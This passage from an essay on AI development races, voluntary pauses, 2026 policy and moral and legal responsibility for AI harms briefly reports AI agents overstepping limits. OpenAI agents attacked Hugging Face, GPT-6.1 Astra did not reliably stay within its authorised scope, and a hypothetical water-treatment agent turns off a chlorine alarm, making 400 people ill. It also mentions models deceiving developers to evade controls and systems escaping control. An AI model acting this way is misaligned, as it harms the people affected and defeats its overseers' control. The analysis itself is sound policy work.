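The game that states are playing depends largely on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues represent this with a parameter C, which measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely. In a simplified version of their model, two equally capable states compete. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, and a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe (the figure in their model). A state that races alone always wins, and if neither races, each has an even chance of winning safely.

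- If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C and holding back is worth 0.5, so it is better to hold back if C is more than about 2.3.
- If the rival races, racing too is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and holding back is worth −0.15C, so it is always better to race.

This is a prisoner's dilemma if C is 1 and a trust dilemma if C is 5. If a second racer doubled the risk to 30%, a state with a C above 2.3 should hold back even if its rival raced.

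Roussel and colleagues also find a case in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, but a rival that is behind takes the opportunity to race. They argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite open letters and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is fairly weak evidence about states, because governments decide whether to race and may not share the public's fears. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

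Companies might slow down even if they cared only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If it is high, the only such outcome is pacing, where firms at the limit of what is safe advance no faster than safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

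Suppose that two firms' profits would each grow by 20% a year if they raced, and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would cut their profit growth to 10% a year. Both would still earn more by slowing down if racing carried more than roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year, though each might be tempted to break away.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder if firms can hide their progress, since one can build up a lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information makes a race more dangerous. Both results can be true because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival pull ahead and react. Transparency is therefore most useful if companies can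 act on what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how large the risk is and where the safe limit lies, which real companies don't.

### What states risk by racing

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a race between the United States and China would create three dangers. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of AI, in which case neither country would win.

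They give several reasons to fear war. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. On the other hand, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Katzke and Futerman add that secrecy poses a dilemma, because a rival that can spy on an AI project can steal the results and keep up, but one that can't has more reason to attack.

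Katzke and Futerman also argue that the reason for racing is what makes the race dangerous. In their view, racing makes strategic sense only if the winner's system could overpower every other military. But losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and the system would probably come from progress too fast for safety research to follow. A government might still race if it thinks it could control the system, or if it fears its rival's victory more than it fears AI.

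Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to develop superhuman AI partly for safety, because a country well ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes that China wouldn't start a preventive war and that Washington would treat safety as an important goal.

They doubt that a race has begun because they don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. If so, a country that races because it believes the story might provoke the race it fears. But public behaviour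 is limited evidence of what a government does in secret, and Alibaba's plans show that at least some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so neither paper independently supports the other.

### Technological determinism and its critics

A technological determinist would say that these incentives are part of a larger pattern. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief that AI will inevitably transform society to theories about the course of history. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams inferred a general law of acceleration from the rate at which coal production was doubling. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was more certain that people would create superhuman intelligence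 than of how they would do it. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to be first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually reaches a plateau, but argues that others take over and keep overall progress exponential.

Nick Bostrom makes the weaker claim that such a transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The condition about trends matters because computing power grows only as long as somebody pays for it. Adams's coal curve also shows how badly such extrapolations can fail.

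The best evidence for determinism may be that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Such cases are a good reason to think that one inventor's restraint makes little difference. But a government might still be able to forbid an invention, and companies might stop developing it without investors.

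The political theorist Langdon Winner held that people are freest to choose when they first introduce a technology, and lose that freedom as money, equipment and habits build up around it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells his example of a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that saved large farms money and eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued over the public money spent on it, many people saw the objectors as enemies of progress. On Winner's view, a technology that was not inevitable at the start may become very hard to stop, and each new data centre makes AI a little harder to restrain.

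Some researchers study how people make AI seem inevitable. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same four moves in both:

- the writer denies being a prophet, then prophesies;
- AGI appears as the next step in human history;
- the writer admits that there are risks, within a hopeful story;
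- the writer's company seems essential to a good outcome, though the essay doesn't present it as a business.

Leach examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. She argues that the witnesses used stories about AI's past and future to support some kinds of regulation and to make others look infeasible or even anti-American.

These studies give good reason to be suspicious when a company says its product is inevitable. But a self-serving claim can still be true, and Barkett doesn't test whether the essays persuaded anyone. Amodei has also since called for slower development, which counts against the view that a company's position determines what its leader says, although he proposes pacing the technology rather than giving it up. Fisher and Severini make the more important point that believing in transformation puts people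 under pressure to be first. That pressure can help bring the transformation about, and people who stopped believing in it would have less reason to hurry.

### Technologies that people have held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued that many people who worry about AI had dismissed slowing it down without seriously considering it. She pointed out that societies often slow or abandon valuable technologies, such as human cloning, nuclear power and some medical research, and that this doesn't take a world government. Regulators can demand more evidence of safety, funders can pay for different work and researchers can decline to do the most dangerous kind. In a 2023 article for *Time*, she compared the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where if one person sprints, everybody may drown, including the sprinter.

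The history of restraint includes failures as well as successes.

| Technology | What people did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety guidelines at Asilomar, California, in 1975 | The pause was short, and the field then grew quickly |
| Babies with edited genes | Many countries banned them | In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins |
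| Biological weapons | States agreed on a ban in 1972, without inspections | The Soviet Union kept a huge secret programme for about two decades |
| Nuclear weapons | A 1968 treaty, with inspections of civilian sites, helped to limit them to nine countries | Earlier plans for international control failed, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads |
| CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | A 1987 treaty led countries to phase them out | Factories in eastern China secretly made one of them in the 2010s, until scientists measured it in the air |

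Gene editing is a strong counterexample to determinism, since a country might hope to gain an advantage from it and hardly anyone has tried. But none of these cases is very close to AI. Industry had substitutes for CFCs, and developing a virus never offered companies a commercial incentive comparable to replacing most human workers. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for rivalry between great powers, and restraint did much more to keep other countries from acquiring them than to keep the leading powers from building more.

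The Soviet programme shows what can happen when nobody is allowed to check compliance. Illegal CFC emissions fell again after scientists traced them, which shows that cheating doesn't have to destroy an agreement if others can detect it.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a setback for people who hoped that companies would restrain themselves. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the game in which everyone knows everyone else's capability, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

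OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some AI training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had further safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

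These pauses are evidence against the most fatalistic view, since companies in fierce competition slowed down somewhat without a law forcing them to. But the pauses set them back only slightly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a developer that stops completely for two weeks ends up with models whose horizon is about 8% shorter than it would have been, compared with about two-thirds shorter after a six-month stop. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Nobody has yet shown that a leading company would accept a delay long enough to lose its position.

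On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. They also report critics' worry that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

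Promising to let evaluators in does not commit a company to slowing down. In November, two months after its chief executive called for restraint, Anthropic reported that its overall rate of progress had doubled. This suggests that calling for restraint had not yet slowed the company itself. That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because in a trust dilemma a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first.

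Governments did less to limit development. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and in October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

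The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. A channel like this could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis and give each side better evidence of the other's intentions, which would help in a trust dilemma. But the agreement does not commit either government to stop development.

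### From a short pause to a lasting agreement

A short pause by one company would lower P(built) much less than a lasting agreement between states. If the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence is 10% each year, the chance over 20 years is 88%. If everyone stopped for five years and then carried on as before, it would still be 79%. If a permanent agreement cut the yearly chance to 1%, it would be 18%. A temporary halt is therefore useful mainly if people spend the time making AI safer, which would lower P(lost if built). Stopping new work also may not remove the danger from systems that already exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

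*Keep The Future Human* proposes that governments begin by regulating computing power, which is easier to track than ideas. Companies would have to report how much computing power they used to train and run their models, and governments would cap it, partly through security features built into the chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, even if they weren't at fault. The rules would become stricter as systems became more capable. Governments could adopt domestic rules first and negotiate internationally later.

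Katzke and Futerman think a verified agreement is promising because a large AI project is hard to hide, since it uses a lot of electricity, chips, building space and skilled people. Inspections needn't be perfect to deter cheating. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding a secret project each year, they would have an 83% chance of catching one that took five years.

The main weakness of a cap on computing power is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. If efficiency doubled every year, the same work would take about a thousandth as much computing power in ten years as it does today. The cap would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites. If a secret project took only one year, the same inspectors would have just a 30% chance of finding it. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely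 available hardware.

Another proposal is for states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and as a last resort with missiles. Its supporters call this mutual assured AI malfunction. It wouldn't require as much trust as a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might gain time but worry that better computer security would leave missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it had wrongly guessed what was inside.

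States can also cooperate on safety without agreeing to stop developing AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it would not have benefited from a Soviet accident. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to alignment, since no state would benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligence. Such cooperation would do little to lower the chance that superintelligence is built, but it might lower the chance of losing control of it if it is built, even if the race continued.

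## Who is responsible for the risk

If companies can slow down, as some did briefly in 2026, people can reasonably hold them responsible for how fast they go. But a machine that learns may do things nobody chose or predicted, and some philosophers have concluded that nobody can fairly be blamed for them. Developers also have two familiar excuses, that the outcome was inevitable and that somebody else would have built the system anyway. All three arguments contain some truth, but none excuses a developer that knowingly takes a serious risk with other people's lives.

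### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. For ordinary products, the instructions determine who was in control. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

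Suppose a lift that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer didn't write the rule the lift followed, because the lift changed its own settings after installation. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed all the errors beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias gives a more worrying example, a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. He calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine to be held responsible for what it did.

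In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who might be guilty of the crime.

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less its choices are theirs, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
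- The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may miss. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer.
- The aircraft would be a suitable target for blame only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires something that can suffer.

Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite conclusions from the gap. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and must therefore adapt its morals and laws to them. Sparrow thinks somebody must be able to answer for every death in war, so armies shouldn't use weapons if nobody can answer for the deaths they cause. On his view, the gap doesn't excuse people who deploy such weapons anyway.

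Matthias's premise is a fairly weak claim about inevitability. He argues that most citizens wouldn't accept leaving tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis undone. That shows people want the machines, but people can decide to go without something they want, particularly if it might kill them.

### Knowingly taking the risk

The best reply to both is that a person can be to blame for losing control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't steer during the seizure, but had chosen to drive knowing one was possible. According to the chapter, a person is morally responsible if they helped to cause the harm, were able to weigh the decision, and knew or should have known what might happen. They don't need to have foreseen the particular accident. The owner of a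 self-driving car can't predict which cyclist it might hit, but knows that such cars can hit cyclists.

Both sides use the example of child soldiers. Sparrow argues that an officer doesn't control what a child does in battle and that the child is too young to blame, so nobody is responsible when the child kills civilians. According to the chapter, most people would probably blame the officer, which seems right because he gave a weapon to someone he knew he couldn't control. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. He treats responsibility for supplying the machine as a separate matter, but it is the main issue with advanced AI.

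In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If their systems later cause the kind of disaster they warned about, it will be especially hard for these leading companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Still, according to the chapter, a gap in responsibility may remain if the harm was unforeseeable. For example, a researcher who in 2010 published a better way to recognise pictures of cats may have contributed to today's AI systems without having any reason to expect them.

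People who knowingly take a risk must answer for it, but they may be able to justify it. We don't blame a surgeon for risking a patient's life if the operation was worth the risk, she took proper care and the patient agreed. AI developers can also point to benefits, such as new medicines. They would find it much harder to show consent, because most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have never agreed to the risk, and many don't know about it.

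People can also be to blame for a risk that never leads to harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong. Suppose ten developers each take a 1% risk of causing a disaster, and one of them is unlucky. All ten took the same risk, so there is a good case for blaming them equally, although only one would have caused any damage for a court to assess. People can therefore judge whether a developer has behaved badly in this sense before any catastrophe happens.

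The chapter adds that a responsibility gap might not matter much even if it existed. Programmers could repair a faulty system without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a victim even if no one is to blame. This argument is fairly convincing for a biased recruitment tool but less so for a system that might escape its developer's control. Such a system may be impossible to repair after it escapes, and the prospect of blame gives people a reason to be careful beforehand.

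### Many hands

Sometimes many people are to blame, and it is hard to sort out who did what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have alerted the captain.

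This differs from a responsibility gap because several people were at fault, and an investigation can discover what each of them did. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that this is harder when the work is divided among machines as well as people. One team may choose a model's training data, another may test the model, an executive may approve its release, and a customer in another country may decide what it can access.

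Thompson proposed judging each official by what they contributed and knew, instead of blaming only the person at the top or the whole organisation. The same approach works for AI companies if they keep good records of who approved what. It also avoids the objection that tracing every disaster to human weakness tells us nothing useful, because it can identify causes that a company can change, such as a test team having two days instead of two weeks.

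### The person nearest the machine

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame,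 but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at that.

A company can put a person in a position to be blamed for mistakes they couldn't prevent simply by requiring them to approve what an AI system does. If the system sends its supervisor 200 requests an hour, the supervisor has 18 seconds for each. Sparrow describes a related problem for fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friends or enemies. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but if the label is wrong, the most important mistake happened earlier. A human supervisor deserves the blame only if they had enough time, information and authority to act differently.

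### "It was inevitable"

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle that people can't be blamed for what they couldn't avoid. A developer might rely on this principle by saying that superhuman AI was coming whatever anybody did. In a simplified version of Frankfurt's example, Jones is thinking about shooting somebody. Unknown to him, Black has put a device in his brain that will make him shoot if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and the device never intervenes. He couldn't have avoided shooting, yet he seems just as guilty as if the device hadn't been there.

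Philosophers still argue about whether Jones had no alternative. But the developer's excuse fails even if Frankfurt was wrong, because the developer did have an alternative. It may have been inevitable that somebody would build the system, but it doesn't follow that this company had to. Even if a crowd is certain to loot a shop, a passer-by can still choose not to join in.

Inevitability can at most excuse someone for the fact that an outcome happened, not for taking part in it. An AI developer must also answer for how it took part, including how carefully it tested the system and whether it told the public what it knew. Taking part may even be admirable. A doctor who can't stop a war may still be right to join the army and treat the wounded. But her defence is that she made things better, which is a much more demanding defence than saying the war would have happened anyway.

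The excuse also works only if the prediction is true. The companies that paused training in 2026 showed that they had some control over the pace of AI development, though perhaps not over whether anyone would eventually build a superintelligence.

### "Someone else would have built it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). The paper begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He wishes his country didn't do such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Most people wouldn't accept this excuse from a hired killer. It is harder to say what is wrong with it, especially for anyone who thinks, as Glover did, that we should judge actions mainly by the difference they make.

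He separates the claim that my action makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. The claim about a small difference often depends on comparing it with a huge problem. Suppose that one company's withdrawal would cut the chance of anyone building a superintelligence from 90% to 85%, and that there would be a 20% chance of its killing everybody. The withdrawal would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or one percentage point. That sounds like very little, but with about 8 billion people alive, it is equivalent to saving 80 million lives on average. (The probabilities are only for illustration.)

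Glover also imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. At first each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty, so the next week each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for their fraction of it, which for each bandit is still 100 beans, or one lunch.

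This principle applies to the ten firms that removed human review of their AI systems, because each firm can be held responsible for the harm its own decision did to the other nine. It doesn't fit a result that happens all at once. If a candidate wins an election by 1,000 votes, one vote fewer wouldn't change the outcome. Building the first superintelligence may be more like an election than like stealing beans, so a developer could still say that its withdrawal would change nothing.

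Glover's main answer to this is to look for side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can do something more useful instead. His refusal may also make colleagues think less of such research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can be self-reinforcing, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped. If one leading AI company withdrew, investors and employees might start to doubt the others, and a government might find it easier to act.

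These effects may be too weak to decide the matter. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work could have a good case for taking the job. A junior engineer at an AI company may be in roughly that position, but the chief executive isn't, because newspapers and governments would notice if a chief executive stopped.

Some developers make a stronger claim, that the system will be safer if they build it. Suppose a careless company working alone has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and a 20% chance of losing control of it if it succeeds. The overall risk of losing control is 16%. If a careful company joins in, the chance that one of them succeeds rises to 95%. Each is equally likely to get there first, and the careful company has only a 10% chance of losing control of its system, so the average for the two is 15%. The overall risk is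 then 0.95 × 15%, or about 14%, slightly lower than before. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and adds five percentage points to each one's chance of losing control, the overall risk becomes 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. A company that offers this defence has to show that it hasn't made the race more dangerous.

Glover doubts that it helps to ask what would happen if everyone made the same choice. Once the choice is fully described, as building a system that others would build anyway, the question usually gives the same answer as asking about one developer's choice alone. But the question is useful for judging companies as a group. Three developers may each be right that the other two would carry on, yet nobody would build the system if all three refused. So even though each may have an excuse for not stopping alone, none has an excuse for refusing to seek an agreement.

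Other moral views give less weight to the difference an action makes. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's paper, mentions two. One is that it is unfair not to do your part, even if nobody is worse off as a result. The other is what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer who said that evil might come into the world, but not through him. Someone who holds this principle won't build a dangerous system even if a rival certainly will. Glover's reasoning is more useful for deciding what to do about a rival, but the principle explains why so many people find the hired killer's excuse repellent.

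### Four kinds of responsibility in one case

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent to a water company, which uses it to run treatment works. The agent turns off a chlorine alarm that has been giving false warnings. A real fault follows, and 400 people fall ill.

An engineer on the night shift had approved the change, along with 59 others that the agent proposed in the same few minutes. The developer had seen the agent turn off alarms in 4 of 1,000 tests and noted the result deep in its documentation. The water company had let the agent change alarm settings so it could employ fewer people at night. A year earlier, inspectors had urged the water regulator to ban such permissions, but the regulator put off the decision.

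| | Part in causing the harm | Blame | Likely legal liability | Duty to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained an agent that turned off the alarm | Considerable, because it knew of the fault and gave a poor warning | Yes, for a defective product or negligence | Correct the fault, or refuse to sell the agent for this use |
| Water company | Gave the agent permission and cut staff | Considerable | Yes, to the people who fell ill | Keep some check that the agent can't turn off |
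| Engineer | Approved the change | Little, unless there was time to notice it | Probably none personally, since employers usually pay for such mistakes | Report that nobody can check so many changes |
| Regulator | Left the practice legal | Some, because its inspectors had warned it | Often none, because the law protects many such decisions | Set rules for every water company |

The agent helped cause the illness, so it belongs in the first column but not the others. The regulator did the least to cause the harm directly, yet it has one of the strongest duties because only it could have made the rule for all water companies at once. The engineer deserves the least blame, even though the engineer's approval came immediately before the accident.

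When two parties are responsible for the same harm, they split a fixed amount of compensation, but one party's blame doesn't reduce the other's. A court that assessed the damage at $40 million might make the developer pay 60% and the water company 40%. But the water company's recklessness doesn't make the developer's warning any better, so both can be seriously to blame.

The developer would deserve much less blame if it had tested the agent thoroughly and nobody had ever seen such behaviour. It might still have to pay, depending on where the accident happened.

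### Liability in California and Europe

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars people and companies sued over an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under AB 316, developers can't defend themselves by saying that their AI agent acted on its own, but they aren't liable for everything their systems do. Under existing law, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. A defendant can still present evidence that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that someone else was partly at fault, or that the harm was unforeseeable. A developer could argue, for example, that no reasonable company would have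 expected the agent to behave that way. The California legislature has therefore rejected the responsibility gap as a general excuse, while leaving courts to decide whether a particular harm was unforeseeable.

The European Union goes further for some injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume a defect. Courts must also consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and the directive covers products sold after that date.

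Under these rules, the parents of the child whom Matthias's robot dog knocked over wouldn't need to prove that anyone at the manufacturer had made a mistake. The executive stuck on the 34th floor would get nothing for the missed meeting, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not lost business. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect in time with the scientific knowledge available. So some unforeseeable harms go uncompensated in Europe too.

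### Duties before anyone is hurt

Liability applies only after something has gone wrong, so legislators have also begun to impose duties in advance. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

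Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently hurt nobody physically, so it wouldn't count under that heading. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A serious warning could therefore fall outside the reporting rules.

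The fines under Senate Bill 53 are also small. The law allows up to $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For the smallest of these developers, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or to run essential services, until December 2027 or August 2028. One of these duties is to make sure a person can safely stop the system.

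American officials are also investigating developers. On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Earlier that month, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

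An investigation doesn't establish fault, but officials can use it to demand documents that show who knew about a danger and who approved a test, which can help with the problem of many hands. The Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that broke its public promises about safety may be easier to pursue than one that took a great risk openly. A Senate inquiry can embarrass a company and lead to new laws, but it can't impose a penalty. The White House accord gives victims no new claim against the companies that signed it.

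### Whether states have a duty to regulate

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It starts from the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, which holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify governments in delaying preventive measures if waiting might lead to irreversible harm. The paper maintains that this is a general principle of international law and combines it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. Since experts generally agree that the risk of extinction is above zero, the paper concludes that states must act to reduce it.

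This argument is a good answer to governments that want proof of the danger before they act. Without building a superintelligence, nobody can prove that it would kill everyone. The argument is weaker as an account of the law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, and a state that rejects their reading could also deny that the principle extends to AI. Even if a state accepts the duty, a risk above zero doesn't determine how much it must do. Almost any powerful new technology might carry some tiny risk of extinction, and so might the failure to develop one.

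They also wrote in early 2025 that existing regulation didn't address the risk of extinction. Since then, Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have dealt with loss of control, though neither goes as far as they want.

States have a stronger moral duty than most other actors, whatever the law turns out to be, because they can do things that companies can't. A government can slow all the developers in its territory at once and negotiate with other governments about developers abroad. The United States and China have the most power to do this, but no international court could easily force either to use it. A small country with no leading developers can still support a treaty and refuse to host a laboratory trying to escape another country's rules.

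### Making the AI system legally responsible

Another way to fill a responsibility gap would be to make the AI system itself legally responsible. Legal personality means the ability to have rights and duties in law, and many nonhuman things already have it. Companies are the most familiar example, but *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) also mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" that would be responsible for damage they caused.

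Chesterman separates two reasons for granting AI systems legal personality. One is practical, as with companies, which can sign contracts and appear in court without every shareholder having to take part. The other is moral, and would apply if AI systems mattered for their own sake. He thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

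His main worry is that makers would use their machines to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured cyclist to sue the car. If the manufacturer had given the car $10 million and it caused $2 billion of damage, the victims would get half a cent for every dollar they had lost. Companies can create a similar problem, but people make a company's decisions, and courts sometimes hold its owners liable if they use it for fraud. Even the people who made an AI system may not understand its decisions.

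A supporter could reply that the law might require every AI person to carry enough insurance. That would help victims, but a government can require developers to buy the same insurance without pretending that the machine is at fault. Chesterman prefers this kind of solution and recommends strict duties of oversight, records that let investigators trace what a system did, and a requirement that somebody set aside money for possible harm.

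The moral reason for treating AI systems as persons would become much stronger if they could suffer. On Sparrow's account, punishing such a system might then make sense, but its developer would still be responsible. Similarly, an employer who sends an untrained worker to do a dangerous job is at fault even though the worker is a person.

### Harms that no company could pay for

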